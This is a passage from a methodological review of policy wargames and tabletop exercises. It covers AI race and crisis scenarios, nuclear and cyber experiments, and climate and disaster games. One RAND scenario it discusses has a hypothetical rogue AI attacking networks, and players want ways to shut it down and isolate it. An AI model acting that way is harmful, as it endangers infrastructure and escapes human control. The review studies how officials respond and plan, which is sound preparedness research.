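| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
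| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Seventeen of the 50 players had government experience, and 11 of those 17 were in the fourth run. In the first three runs, 33 of the 39 players were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. The third run had no principals at all, although the report implies that every group included some. So when Smith and colleagues write that participants in all four runs wanted something, they are mostly reporting what analysts think officials would need. Only the fourth run is good evidence of what a group of officials would ask for.

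The main finding is that the players' response depended on who they blamed for the attack. If China was behind it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were behind it, the players might need a broad coalition that included China. A rogue AI would require rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time, so players in all four runs wanted the government to get better at tracing AI-enabled attacks.

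The scenario made it almost certain that blame would come up, because the designers withheld the attacker's identity, suggested several culprits and invited players to discuss attribution. The players' view that the possible responses exclude one another is more informative. It doesn't follow from the script alone, and it explains why a wrong guess would do so much damage. The players also found measures that would help regardless of who was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

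Players in all four runs also wanted ways to shut down selected machines and attack the rogue AI, backup systems for essential services, and a private channel to China for this kind of emergency. Only one group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks as well. If that group was right, the international cooperation that the other groups recommended would fail unless governments already had another way to communicate. Counting how many groups raised a point can therefore hide how much it matters.

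Players also named the capabilities they needed without having to give anything up for them, and the organisers had set out to collect capabilities and plans, so a long list was likely. A simple improvement would be to give each group a limited budget and ask it to choose. Notetakers recorded both what players asked for and what their discussion implied they needed, so some items are interpretations by RAND's staff.

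Smith and colleagues say in a footnote that they made small changes to the scenario and the proposed responses between runs to sharpen the discussion, but they don't list the changes. If the fourth group had argued differently from the others, readers couldn't tell whether this was because its members were officials or because the scenario had changed. Companion modellers also revise a game after each session, but their charter commits them to making its underlying assumptions explicit. RAND could have come close to that standard by including a table of what it changed, when, and in response to which discussion.

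RAND's plans for further runs are more ambitious. Smith and colleagues suggest giving players a tool that quickly identifies the attacker, or a country with better-protected infrastructure, to see whether these help. They could also give players a finished response plan to criticise. Either approach would let new players try out ideas from the first four runs' wish list, though a fair comparison would require keeping the rest of the scenario the same.

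### The other Day After scenarios

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of a scenario about a race to AGI. American intelligence reports that China will spend 200 billion dollars to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, an American company says its system has already reached AGI and asks the government for support.

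Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American research or hinder China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Players' recommendations also depended on whether they thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage, and on what they meant by AGI.

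This is one of the clearest findings about players in the series. The players in a run received the same briefing, so their disagreements must have come from something they brought with them, plausibly their beliefs about the first-mover advantage. But Predd and colleagues identify those beliefs from the discussion, and some players may have chosen a policy first and then found reasons for it. A short questionnaire before the briefing would help settle this.

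*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published set, ten runs with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to acquire similar biological weapons. Players disagreed about whether AI merely adds to existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally, and about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. They gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. That choice is reasonable, but a scenario about an escaped virus makes it very likely.

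RAND has also used the method in Europe. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so it could not act against the company without admitting a failure of its own. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable model that anyone could download, and the government lost its leverage over the first developer.

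Players there spent time debating whether they were facing a national crisis, and wanted governments to agree on thresholds beforehand. They also had to rely on the developer's own assessment of its model. Shamir and colleagues therefore list independent technical expertise among the priorities. American players had asked for similar expertise in Two Moonshots, to judge technical claims, and in Robot Insurgency, to analyse the AI quickly.

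Players asked for people with technical expertise across three scenarios and four countries, which deserves more attention than a request from a single session. However, all three scenarios left the government without an important piece of technical information, so players were always likely to ask for people who could supply it. A useful check would be to run a scenario in which officials have good information but disagree about what to do. If players still put technical expertise near the top of their list, the missing information would be a less convincing explanation for the request.

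RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) combines five tabletop exercises with interviews and a literature review to identify what businesses and civil society could do about AI risks. Its proposals include safety criteria in large buyers' contracts and a named executive responsible for AI at smaller companies. Drawing on several sources gives the proposals more support than the games alone would, but makes it hard to tell what the games contributed.

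### Paths, requests and probabilities

The two designs have nearly opposite strengths. In the AI Futures exercise, decisions accumulate for hours, so a missile strike in one round can change the value of Taiwan in the next. This makes the exercise useful for finding sequences of events that nobody had planned. But because each run takes a different course, it is hard to say why two of them ended differently. RAND's players can't change the direction of the story, and their sessions reveal little about long-term consequences. But the organisers can put the same problem to a minister, a general and a junior analyst, and see where their requests agree.

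Neither design can be used to estimate real-world probabilities. A rogue AI attacked in all four runs of Robot Insurgency because RAND had written the attack into the script. Smith and colleagues chose to emphasise loss of control because the potential harm is so large, and they acknowledge that it is unclear how such a risk might appear. Players in the AI Futures exercise do influence the ending, so a count of endings would at least describe their behaviour. But if 3 of 30 runs ended in a world war, the 10% would apply only to games that start with a successful theft, follow the AI 2027 schedule and have these players and facilitators.

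Lawson (2026) argues in *The Day After 2* that news media have for decades treated cyber-disaster scenarios as evidence of the threat they depict, on the reasoning that if serious people are worried, everyone should be. RAND made the "day after" format an official method in the early 1990s, and a 1996 study included a scenario of devastating Iranian cyberattacks on the United States and Iran's neighbours. Lawson observes that in the present war with Iran, cyberattacks have so far been Iran's least effective response.

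One scenario that differs from later events doesn't discredit the method, since its purpose was to prepare for a possibility. But the mismatch is a reason to be suspicious when someone cites an exercise to show that a disaster is likely. Lawson also warns that companies can use such scenarios to tell members of Congress a story that suits them. He is specifically criticizing the planning by AI companies that Axios reported, though he accepts that contingency planning is important.

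When a long game produces an unexpected situation, such as strikes that destroy most of the world's data centres, organisers could present it to several groups of officials in a short exercise. If every group asks how quickly Taiwan can replace the chips, analysts can work on that question without first estimating how likely the strikes are.

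## Controlled experiments: how players and rules change results

Notes taken during play rarely show why two runs of an AI race game ended differently. To find out, designers of experimental wargames keep the scenario fixed, change one feature, randomly assign groups to versions of the game, and compare their decisions. Random assignment spreads bold and cautious players about evenly across the versions, even though nobody can reliably sort them in advance. If the decisions then differ by more than chance would usually produce, the changed feature is the likely cause.

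Schechter, Schneider and Shaffer (2021), in *Wargaming as a Methodology*, treat experimental design as a matter of degree. A designer who wants to isolate a cause accepts a simpler scenario and a facilitator who reads from a script. This increases internal validity, which is confidence that the change in the game caused the change in the decisions. Repeating the game with similar players doesn't establish external validity, which is whether the same thing would happen outside the game.

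Experiments also need many runs. Suppose teams break an agreement in 70% of runs, and a designer thinks inspections would reduce this to 50%. The designer would need about 93 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual threshold of statistical significance. With the 43 runs of Intelligence Rising split in half, a designer could reliably detect only a drop to below 30%. This is why experimental wargames tend to be short and simple.

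### SIGNAL: 425 online nuclear games

Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, used an online game called SIGNAL to study an old dispute about "tailored" nuclear weapons, which have a low explosive yield or some other special effect. Some strategists think such weapons are more tempting to use, while others think they make threats more credible and so prevent war. Historical evidence can't settle the dispute because nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

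Three players, Green, Purple and Orange, compete over five rounds for infrastructure, resources and territory on a map of hexagons. In each round, they first signal what they might do by placing tokens and face-down cards, and they may bluff. They then act in random order and collect income. Fixed rules decide every result, so there is no facilitator to persuade. Only Green and Purple have nuclear weapons. In 209 games, these were all high-yield weapons, which each permanently destroy six hexagons. In the other 216 games, both players also had a low-yield weapon that destroys one hexagon and a weapon that disables infrastructure with an electromagnetic pulse.

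The regression results imply that someone used a nuclear weapon in about 73% of games in each group. Tailored weapons raised the estimated odds by 2%, which is indistinguishable from no effect, and the margin of error runs from about a third lower to more than 50% higher. The experiment therefore rules out a very large effect on play in SIGNAL, but not a moderate one.

Players knew that the fifth round was the last, so they could strike then without fear of revenge. When Reddie and Goldblum repeated the analysis without that round, the share of games with nuclear use fell from 73% to about 63%. Removing any round would lower the share somewhat. If the risk of a first strike were the same in every round, 73% over five rounds would mean about 65% over four. The comparison is approximate because some games ended early, but it gives little sign that nuclear war broke out unusually often at the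 end. Without the last round, the estimated effect of tailored weapons rose to 24% higher odds, which was still not statistically significant.

### The same question as a survey

Reddie and Goldblum also surveyed 208 people on this question. Respondents advised a leader as a crisis grew from a rival's plan for a military base to a cyberattack and then a nuclear threat. When both sides had only high-yield weapons, 33% recommended using a nuclear weapon at some point, compared with 64% when both also had tailored weapons. (The article's text gives a smaller effect than its table, but only the table's figure fits the other numbers.) The share recommending high-yield weapons fell from 33% to 20%, so some respondents were choosing smaller weapons instead of larger ones.

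An effect that was very large in the survey was therefore close to zero in the game. In the World Economic Forum's *Researchers want you to play this game to understand the risks* (2019), Reddie explains why he would trust the game more. Survey respondents neither win nor lose by their answers, whereas players with win conditions are "arguably more likely" to show how they would respond. This is reasonable, but SIGNAL's players were trying to win points and didn't have to weigh the loss of real cities, as a government would.

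The two methods also measured different things. Survey respondents could recommend as many options as they liked, and those with tailored weapons had three nuclear options instead of one. If people chose each of three options independently 20% of the time, 49% would choose at least one. When Reddie and Goldblum counted only respondents' first choices, about 9% of one group and 15% of the other chose a nuclear option, and the difference was no longer significant. Part of the gap between survey and game may therefore come from the longer list.

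The comparison also shows how much the setting matters even when the weapons are the same. With high-yield arsenals, a third of survey respondents recommended nuclear use, while nearly three quarters of games included it. In each game, two armed players have five rounds in which to start a nuclear war, and they compete for a score in which one player's gain is another's loss. Neither percentage is an estimate of how often real crises turn nuclear.

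### A cyberweapon against nuclear command

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) studied groups instead of individuals. Its International Crisis Wargame had 580 players in 115 teams of four to six. They played at universities, military colleges and a national laboratory, in several countries and online. Each team acted as the cabinet of "Our State", whose neighbour, "Other State", had seized a disputed region. In a second scenario, Other State invaded and prepared its nuclear forces.

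The designers varied whether teams had an exploit, a way to break into Other State's nuclear command system and stop it from launching, and whether Other State had one against them. The two handouts that told teams about these exploits used almost identical language about how well the attack would work and how uncertain its duration was. Teams chose from 16 possible actions and explained their plans in writing. No opponent responded and nobody adjudicated their moves, so every team that played the second scenario started it from the same position.

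| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

Schneider and colleagues found that teams with an exploit became more aggressive, while many players in vulnerable teams said that their weakness had restrained them. Many scholars had instead expected a vulnerable state to strike first, before it lost control of its weapons. Some vulnerable teams still responded dangerously by letting lower commanders or automatic systems launch their weapons.

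The gap in nuclear alerts could be due to luck, because it is about 11 percentage points and, with so few teams, the margin of error is about 17. The evidence on nuclear use is stronger, although only nine of the 97 teams in the second scenario used nuclear weapons. All nine had the exploit, compared with about half of all teams, and the probability of this happening by luck is roughly 1 in 500. The difference between 21% and 11% depends on two or three teams, so it means little.

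Without an opponent, a vulnerable team could worry about losing control of its weapons but could never lose it. This makes teams easier to compare, but it may also have made players fear the vulnerability less than they were drawn to the exploit. An AI race game would have the same problem if it warned a team about espionage but never let anyone steal anything.

More than 30% of the teams that had no exploit still wrote one into their plans for the second scenario. They were already confident in cyberweapons, and the instructions didn't change that. Designers who change one card in an AI race game should therefore check whether players believe it. A short quiz before play would show whether a team without access to a rival's model weights knows it has none.

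### Experts and other players

Both programmes offer evidence on whether a game needs experts. SIGNAL's players included people from a Berkeley laboratory and from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Reddie and Goldblum asked them about their education, their knowledge of nuclear issues and any work in national security. None of these characteristics had a significant effect on whether a game turned nuclear. Players who reported knowledge of nuclear issues had about 26% lower odds of striking first, but this result was significant only at a lenient threshold. Each additional player with a national security background raised the odds of high-yield nuclear use by about 40%. The researchers tested six characteristics against several outcomes, so chance alone could produce a result or two like these.

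The players in the International Crisis Wargame were more experienced, and 56% of them described themselves as senior professionals. Schneider and colleagues leave the effect of expertise to later research, but they do report counts by team. In the second scenario, 81% of teams with a nuclear expert put their forces on alert, compared with 82% of teams without one. Six of the 48 teams with an expert used nuclear weapons, as did three of the 49 without one. These numbers are too small to show that experts are more dangerous, but they don't support the idea that experts are reliably more careful.

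This is mildly encouraging for anyone who has to test a rule with students. But self-reported knowledge of nuclear issues isn't the same as a defence minister's experience, and Reddie (2024) still lists elite and non-elite play as a sampling question for wargames. Both experiments also gave players the technical facts they needed, whereas players in an AI race game often have to judge whether a research plan is feasible, so expertise probably matters more there. The International Crisis Wargame can't show whether a survey would have given different results, because its surveys asked players about decisions they had just made.

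### Recording a change of mind

Games can also record decisions that would leave no trace in real life. If a government plans an attack, receives a threat and does nothing, outsiders can't tell whether the threat worked or no attack was ever coming. *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) describes a game called Tantalus that separates the plan from the action. Players choose a move, then see any threats from other players, and may change the move if a threat concerns it. The data come from 394 games with 1,090 players.

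Threats stopped planned cyberattacks about as often as they stopped planned conventional attacks. But players made threats much less often when they expected a cyberattack, as if they thought the attack was inevitable. Booth and Reddie conclude that states are neglecting a tool that works. However, the game lets players reconsider only if they receive a relevant threat. Some would change their minds without a threat if they had the chance, so the game could overstate how well threats work. The designers could correct for this by letting some unthreatened players reconsider too.

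An AI race game could use this method to study deployment. Each team would write down whether it plans to release its most advanced system, hear its rivals' promises and warnings, and then decide. Organisers could see whether a promise to wait changed anyone's plan, which they can't tell from the final decision alone.

### Role-play as a forecast

These experiments show how players respond to a rule, but not whether governments would respond the same way. One way to test that is to have people role-play a real conflict and compare their decision with what happened. Avin and colleagues cite such tests by Green, Graefe and Armstrong. Experts and novices forecast badly when they only tried to imagine themselves in the other side's position. Groups whose members took the parties' roles and interacted predicted the real decisions much more accurately.

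The proposed explanation is that nobody can work out alone how several people with conflicting aims will react to one another. Participants in a role-play don't have to, because they see the reactions happen. Armstrong recommends the method for situations in which people expect large changes and the decision makers are in conflict, and AI races meet both conditions.

The reliability of such a test depends on which conflicts the researchers choose. If they favour cases with surprising endings, ordinary judgement will look worse than it usually is, and a method that produces unusual endings will look better. A fair test would draw cases at random from a list compiled by someone else. The researchers should also check that participants don't recognise the case, because a player who remembers how a strike ended can give the outcome without forecasting it.

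Scoring can also shift the results. Random guessing among four possible outcomes is right 25% of the time, but this rises to about half if the researchers merge the outcomes into two broad categories. Someone must also judge whether a group's partial compromise matches a real settlement with different terms, and that person shouldn't know which method produced the forecast. To justify bringing a group together, role-play needs to forecast more accurately than both unaided judgement and game theory, which works out each side's best response to the others.

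Even a good record of predicting single decisions would not carry over easily to an AI race game with four to six turns. If a group predicts each decision correctly 60% of the time, and each prediction is independent, it gets five in a row right only 8% of the time. Players in a takeoff game also have to imagine both the decisions and the technology, whereas players simulating a dispute between known parties know roughly what is at stake. The forecasting tests are therefore a reason to take seriously a single, well-described choice in an AI race game, such as how a company responds to a demand for inspections, but not the whole sequence of events that follows from it.

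### An AI race for money

The most direct experiment on the subject is much simpler than Intelligence Rising. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the study. Participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also earned 1.4 units more in that round, whatever the other player did. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) later had language models play the same game.

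A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The company ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and a tie split the prize. A winner, or a player who tied, could then lose everything. The probability of this was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 60% for some pairs and 90% for others.

The data supported none of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. Players chose Unsafe about equally often at both levels of risk, and their appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, did not predict their choices. The researchers later added a version with a maximum risk of 10%, in which play differed by about a third of a standard deviation. Players most likely chose Unsafe more often in that version, though a figure caption in the article gives the opposite direction. The three versions ran on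 different dates, so the researchers could not have randomly assigned a single pool of recruits among them.

The scoring helps explain why a higher risk had so little effect. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the opponent always chooses Safe. A player who does the same earns 9 units and half the prize, for a total of 59. A player who chooses Unsafe just once finishes half a step ahead, wins the whole prize, and faces only a ninth of the maximum risk. That player can expect far more than 59 units whether the maximum risk is 60% (103 units) or 90% (99 units).

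The finding in the study's title comes from a later, exploratory analysis. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so, and the researchers also report that falling behind encouraged it. They attribute this to a fear of falling behind, but there is a simpler explanation in the rules. Only a player who wins or ties can suffer a setback, so someone who expects to lose can choose Unsafe for the higher pay without risking one.

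The statistics are also less clear than the title suggests. In the main regression, players who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, but the estimated relationship was reversed if both had chosen Unsafe. The estimated effect of an opponent's unsafe choice depends on the statistical model. In the main regression, it raised the odds of an unsafe reply by about 90%. In a model that allows for some pairs being more reckless than others, the estimated increase was about 33% and narrowly missed statistical significance.

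Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their exploratory results don't establish cause and effect, and that they never varied the competition itself. A stronger experiment would have some people race and others develop the technology alone, with the same risks and payments. It could also let one company's setback wipe out both players' earnings, because the danger in most AI race games is that one team's unsafe system harms everyone. Nobody in this experiment could harm a rival that way.

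### Biases that come from the design

The same design choices can affect any of these games, including those run outside experiments. The table separates effects with some experimental support from those based on the judgement of people who run games, and gives a check for each.

| Design feature | How it can change play | Evidence | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available roles | Players favour their own role's interests, and absent actors can't object | Experiments on how roles affect judgement; practitioners' judgement on absent actors | Add another team in half the runs |
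| Scoring | Points for being ahead reward risky or hostile moves | Experiments with contests | Let half the groups win jointly |
| Compressed time | Players act before they can consult or verify | Practitioners' judgement | Double the discussion time in half the runs |
| Known last turn | Players can attack or cheat without facing revenge | Indirect and weak evidence from SIGNAL | Use dice to end half the runs |
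| Facilitator's discretion | Results follow what the facilitator expects | Practitioners' judgement | Have two facilitators rule on the same moves |
| No real stakes | Players lose nothing when a simulated disaster happens | SIGNAL's survey comparison, which doesn't isolate stakes | Vary the payment, or make players defend their choices |
| Cultural distance | Players act out a stereotype of another country | Practitioners' judgement | Give the same role a real or an invented country's name |

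**Roles.** Avin and colleagues cite two experiments. In the first, Cyert, March and Starbuck gave people the same data and found that their forecasts differed significantly with the role they played. In the second, Babcock and colleagues found that role-players interpreted briefing material in ways that suited their roles. In an AI race game, a player may sincerely come to think that a system is safe because their company built it. Organisers could measure this by asking players how safe the system is before and after they learn their roles. Neither experiment shows what happens when a role, such as a European regulator, is missing, so that part of the argument still depends on judgement.

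**Scoring.** In the contest experiments that Fernández Domingos and Han review, people often took more risks when this improved their relative position, when they were unlikely to win, or when the winner took nearly everything. All three conditions can apply to a team that is behind in an AI race game. A win condition based on a lead therefore probably encourages recklessness, although those experiments did not use wargames. Reddie and Goldblum list the effect of different win conditions among the questions for future research.

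**Time.** In Intelligence Rising, two years pass in half an hour, so a player has no chance to sleep on a decision, ask a lawyer or wait for a test result. This probably leads teams to act on their first idea and miss chances to cooperate. But time pressure could also prevent an elaborate betrayal that a team would have planned if it had a week. Longer discussions might therefore make play either more or less peaceful.

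Organisers can easily hide when a game will end by rolling dice, as in the laboratory race. To isolate the effect of a known ending, both versions of the game need the same average length. For example, half the groups could play exactly six turns, while the others play at least four, with a one-in-three chance of stopping after the fourth turn and each turn after that. Both versions average six turns. If only the groups with a fixed ending rush to deploy on turn six, the known ending is the likely reason.

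Swapping facilitators between runs would show how much their expectations shape the story, but it would take many runs because the players differ too. A quicker check, which needs no new players, is to take 40 moves from past games, remove the results, and have several facilitators decide separately what each move would achieve. If they agree on 36, the differences between facilitators probably matter little to the final story, but if they agree on only 22, a player's success depends largely on who is facilitating.

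Small payments can make people take a game more seriously, but the stakes remain far lower than the loss of a city or the collapse of a company. Organisers could test whether stakes change behaviour by comparing games played for no payment, £2 and £20. If players behave the same at all three levels, adding money probably won't make the game more realistic. If they become steadily more careful as the payment rises, unpaid games probably exaggerate recklessness. Having to justify a decision to respected colleagues may imitate the pressures of office better than money does, because officials also have reputations to protect.

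**Culture.** SIGNAL and the International Crisis Wargame used invented countries so that players would not act out their ideas of real ones. In AI race games, the Chinese roles often go to people who know little about Chinese politics. Organisers could give two groups identical powers and briefings but call the state "China" in one and "Purple" in the other. Any difference in play would show what players associate with the name. To learn what a Chinese government would do, the organisers would need people who have worked with one.

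Results can also vary with where people play. In the first scenario of the International Crisis Wargame, 7 of 12 teams in Argentina put nuclear forces on alert, while none of the 7 teams at Tufts University did. These results are among the most extreme of the twelve events listed, so they don't prove a cultural difference. But an organiser who had visited only one of the two places would have formed a very different impression of how players behave depending on which one it was.

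### Does control remove the creativity?

Schechter and colleagues observe that the close-knit communities around wargaming have often resisted social science methods. Their objection is worth answering, because a good open-ended game can produce an idea that its designer would never have thought of. The dispute goes back at least to two rival RAND games of the 1950s. According to Emery's *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), one side hoped that quantitative games could make international politics a predictive science, while the other saw politics as an art and valued games for the intuition and judgement that players had to exercise.

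Defenders of experiments reply that strict rules leave plenty of room for invention. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* compares experimental wargames to chess, which allows deep creativity under fixed rules. The experiments give this some support. SIGNAL's players tried to negotiate no-first-use pledges and offered to protect the player without nuclear weapons. In the International Crisis Wargame, one team removed its head of state for pushing to use nuclear weapons.

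But governments sometimes do something like adding a piece or agreeing on a new way to win, which a chess player can't do. SIGNAL's players could promise not to strike first, but the rules gave them no way to create an inspectorate that would make the promise believable. In an AI race, the most valuable moves may be creating new institutions of this kind. The objection is therefore right about games meant to find new options, but much weaker for games meant to test an option somebody has already found.

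An organiser can combine open games with controlled experiments. Suppose a team in a long, open game proposes that rival companies station engineers in each other's laboratories. The organiser could turn that idea into a card and write a 20-minute game about a single decision, whether to deploy now or wait. Only half the groups would receive the card. With about 90 groups with the card and 90 without, the experiment would have a good chance of detecting a drop in early deployment from 70% to 50% of groups. Players could still invent their own reasons for trusting or deceiving the visiting engineers.

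## Surveys and interviews: what play does to beliefs

Wargame experiments mostly measure what players decide during the game. Many organisers of AI race games also hope to change what players think once they are back at work. After a game in which one company steals another's model weights, a minister may know more about how such thefts work, feel more concerned about them, or think a theft within two years is more likely. The minister may also act differently, for example by ordering a review of a laboratory's security.

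These four effects can occur separately. The minister could learn a lot about theft and conclude that it is harder than the newspapers suggest, or feel alarmed for a week and do nothing. Researchers can check knowledge straight away and a forecast once its date has passed. Greater concern is an improvement only if the player was too relaxed before the game.

### What a before-and-after survey leaves open

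Most evaluations give players the same questionnaire before and after the game. Suppose players put the chance of a serious AI accident within five years at 20% on average before playing and 30% afterwards. The game may have caused the rise, but so may a news story, the facilitator's introductory talk, or the first questionnaire, by making people consider the question for the first time. If a similar group that didn't play moves from 20% to 27% over the same period, the game accounts for only about 3 of the 10 points.

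Self-selection limits who the result applies to. People who volunteer for a game about AI risk may already be worried, so their estimates of the risk have little room to rise, or they may be unusually open to persuasion. Selection happens again if some players skip the final questionnaire. Suppose 40 of 100 players raise their estimates by 10 points, 40 lower them by 10 points, and 20 don't change. The average change is zero. But if the questionnaire is returned by 30 of the players who raised their estimates, 10 who lowered them, and 10 who didn't change, the survey shows an average rise of 4 points.

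Players may also want to please a facilitator who has just spent three hours entertaining them. This affects questions about concern more than factual questions, because wanting to please doesn't help players know the right answer. Finally, a survey at the end of a session measures feelings when they are strongest, so finding out what lasts requires a later survey.

### Climate role-plays

*Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* (Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues, 2018) evaluates World Climate, a game about UN climate negotiations. Six delegations pledge to cut emissions, and the facilitator enters their pledges into a climate model that shows the resulting warming within about a second. In the researchers' experience, the first pledges always fail to keep warming below 2 °C, so the players ask why and negotiate again.

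The 39 sessions took place in eight countries and lasted between an hour and a half and three hours. Of the 2,042 participants, 42% gave usable answers both before and after playing. The last column of the table shows each change divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much players differ. By convention, 0.3 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Measure | Before | After | Change in standard deviations |
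|---|---|---|---|
| Knew that humans are the main cause of climate change | 74% | 85% | 0.27 |
| Understood how carbon dioxide builds up | 33% | 50% | 0.35 |
| Knowledge of impacts (0 to 1) | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Feeling of urgency (0 to 1) | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Hope (0 to 1) | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Intention to act (0 to 1) | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.28 |

The result for carbon dioxide is the most convincing. The amount in the air keeps rising as long as more enters than leaves, like water in a bathtub that fills faster than it drains. Many people think it stops rising as soon as emissions stop rising. The question has a right answer, and players saw in the model that their expectations on this point were wrong, but half of them still got it wrong after the game.

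Rooney-Varga and colleagues had no comparison group, but they checked for self-selection. About 44% of the participants had to play as part of a course or programme unrelated to climate change, and their gains were similar to those of the volunteers. The sense of urgency also rose among Americans who opposed government regulation of markets, from 0.70 to 0.77. These checks make it less likely that the game persuades only people who already agree with its message. They don't rule out that participants gave the answers they thought were wanted, and members of the project team led most of the sessions.

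The researchers also report that the game had the largest effect on people who started out least engaged, but their figures don't establish this. Urgency rose from 0.59 to 0.69 in the lowest third of players and slipped from 0.88 to 0.87 in the highest third. They attribute the difference to a ceiling effect, since people near the top of a scale can't rise much further. But extreme scores also tend to move back towards the average when people answer the same questions again, because some of them were extreme by chance. If everyone gained 0.045 and chance moved both groups 0.055 towards the middle, the lowest third would rise by 0.10 and the highest would fall by 0.01, as reported.

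Players whose urgency and hope rose most also reported the largest increases in their intention to act, while gains in knowledge were not linked to those increases. Rooney-Varga and colleagues conclude that feelings matter more than facts for motivating action. They may be right, but players reported their feelings and intentions on the same form, so general enthusiasm could have raised both. Nobody checked whether the players later did what they intended.

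Rumore, Schenk and Susskind (2016) followed up with participants more extensively in *Role-play Simulations for Climate Change Adaptation Education and Engagement*. They wrote a role-play for each of four coastal towns in New England, using local climate projections and political disputes, and brought residents and officials together to play. They surveyed 510 people before and after the workshops and interviewed 140 participants four to six weeks later.

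Participants became more concerned about local risks, more convinced that their town should act, and more confident that it could. All three changes were statistically significant, but they may have been small. With 510 people, an average change of less than a tenth of a standard deviation can be significant.

Confidence fell slightly among people who had been very confident beforehand. Chance could explain some of this too, but these participants said they had become less confident because the game showed them how hard adaptation would be. Rumore and colleagues found the same reaction among some of the 76 planners and other stakeholders who played a related game, about a new highway, in Rotterdam, Singapore and Boston. One player had not thought uncertainty was much of a problem until they met people with other priorities. Interviews like these can reveal what a player learned, which a change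 in a score can't.

After the New England workshops, 72% of participants wanted their town to make decisions by building consensus. They had just gone through that process in the workshops, so the figure partly reflects whether they enjoyed it. All four towns began using the climate projections in their planning. This is one of the few reports of real action after a game, but the researchers attribute it to their whole two-year project, not just the role-plays.

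### Strong feelings and unchanged opinions

A randomised experiment had less encouraging results. In *Promoting Pro-environmental Beliefs and Behaviour*, Muradova and Beauvais (2025) randomly assigned 1,738 people in Britain and 1,290 in the United States to one of two text games. In the climate game, players lived through fires, floods and food shortages about a hundred years from now. In the other, they fought winged beasts on a fantasy island. Players chose what to do at every step, and the climate game took 17 to 20 minutes.

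The climate game raised players' empathic concern by just over one standard deviation in Britain and 0.72 standard deviations in the United States, and it left them feeling sadder and more helpless. But it had no detectable overall effect on whether they believed in climate change, expected it to harm them, or supported climate policies. In Britain, about 49% of the climate players were willing to sign a climate petition, compared with about 48% of the fantasy players.

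The question about personal harm is the closest to a forecast. On a five-point scale, the climate game raised the average answer by 0.07 in Britain and 0.03 in the United States. The margins of error rule out a rise of more than about 0.2 points in either country. The British average had plenty of room to rise, since it was only 2.76 in the fantasy group.

The British results also show why a comparison group matters. People who played the climate game became more willing to discuss climate change, but so did people who played a game about fighting winged beasts, probably because everyone had read half a page about climate change before playing. The climate players' increase was slightly larger, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. If the researchers had only surveyed the climate players before and after the game, it would have looked like a success.

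The gains in World Climate may still be real. World Climate is a group negotiation in which players can improve the outcome by trying again, whereas every path through the text game ends badly. Muradova and Beauvais suspect that hopelessness discouraged players from acting. An AI race game has a format like World Climate's but often ends more like the text game. Testing World Climate against a placebo game would show how much of the difference between the two studies comes from the games and how much from the comparison group.

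### Forty-two evaluations of disaster games

Few researchers have used designs this demanding. *Gamified Disaster Education*, a 2026 review by Heidenreich, Kox and colleagues, covers 132 publications on games about floods, earthquakes and other natural hazards. Only 42 evaluated the game's effect on its players. Of these, 34 compared players' answers before and after the game, eight had a control group, five surveyed players again later, and three compared versions of the game. Only one reported what players actually did afterwards, which was to form a community flood partnership.

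Gains in knowledge are the most common finding, and most of the evidence for them comes from tests with right and wrong answers. But many researchers gave players the same test twice, and the review found no discussion of whether players remembered the questions. Researchers also rarely published negative results, and none had preregistered a study by publicly stating its methods in advance. Heidenreich and colleagues therefore assume that disappointing evaluations are missing from the literature.

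Comparison with control groups changed the conclusions of some studies. In New Zealand, players became more confident that they could cope with a disaster, but they did no better than people who had read a leaflet. In Turkey, players learned more than people taught by traditional methods but less than people who took part in a drill. An organiser who wants to teach officials about AI should therefore compare a game with a good briefing or a rehearsal, because a leaflet might work as well as a four-hour game and take less time.

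### Does building a model together change behaviour?

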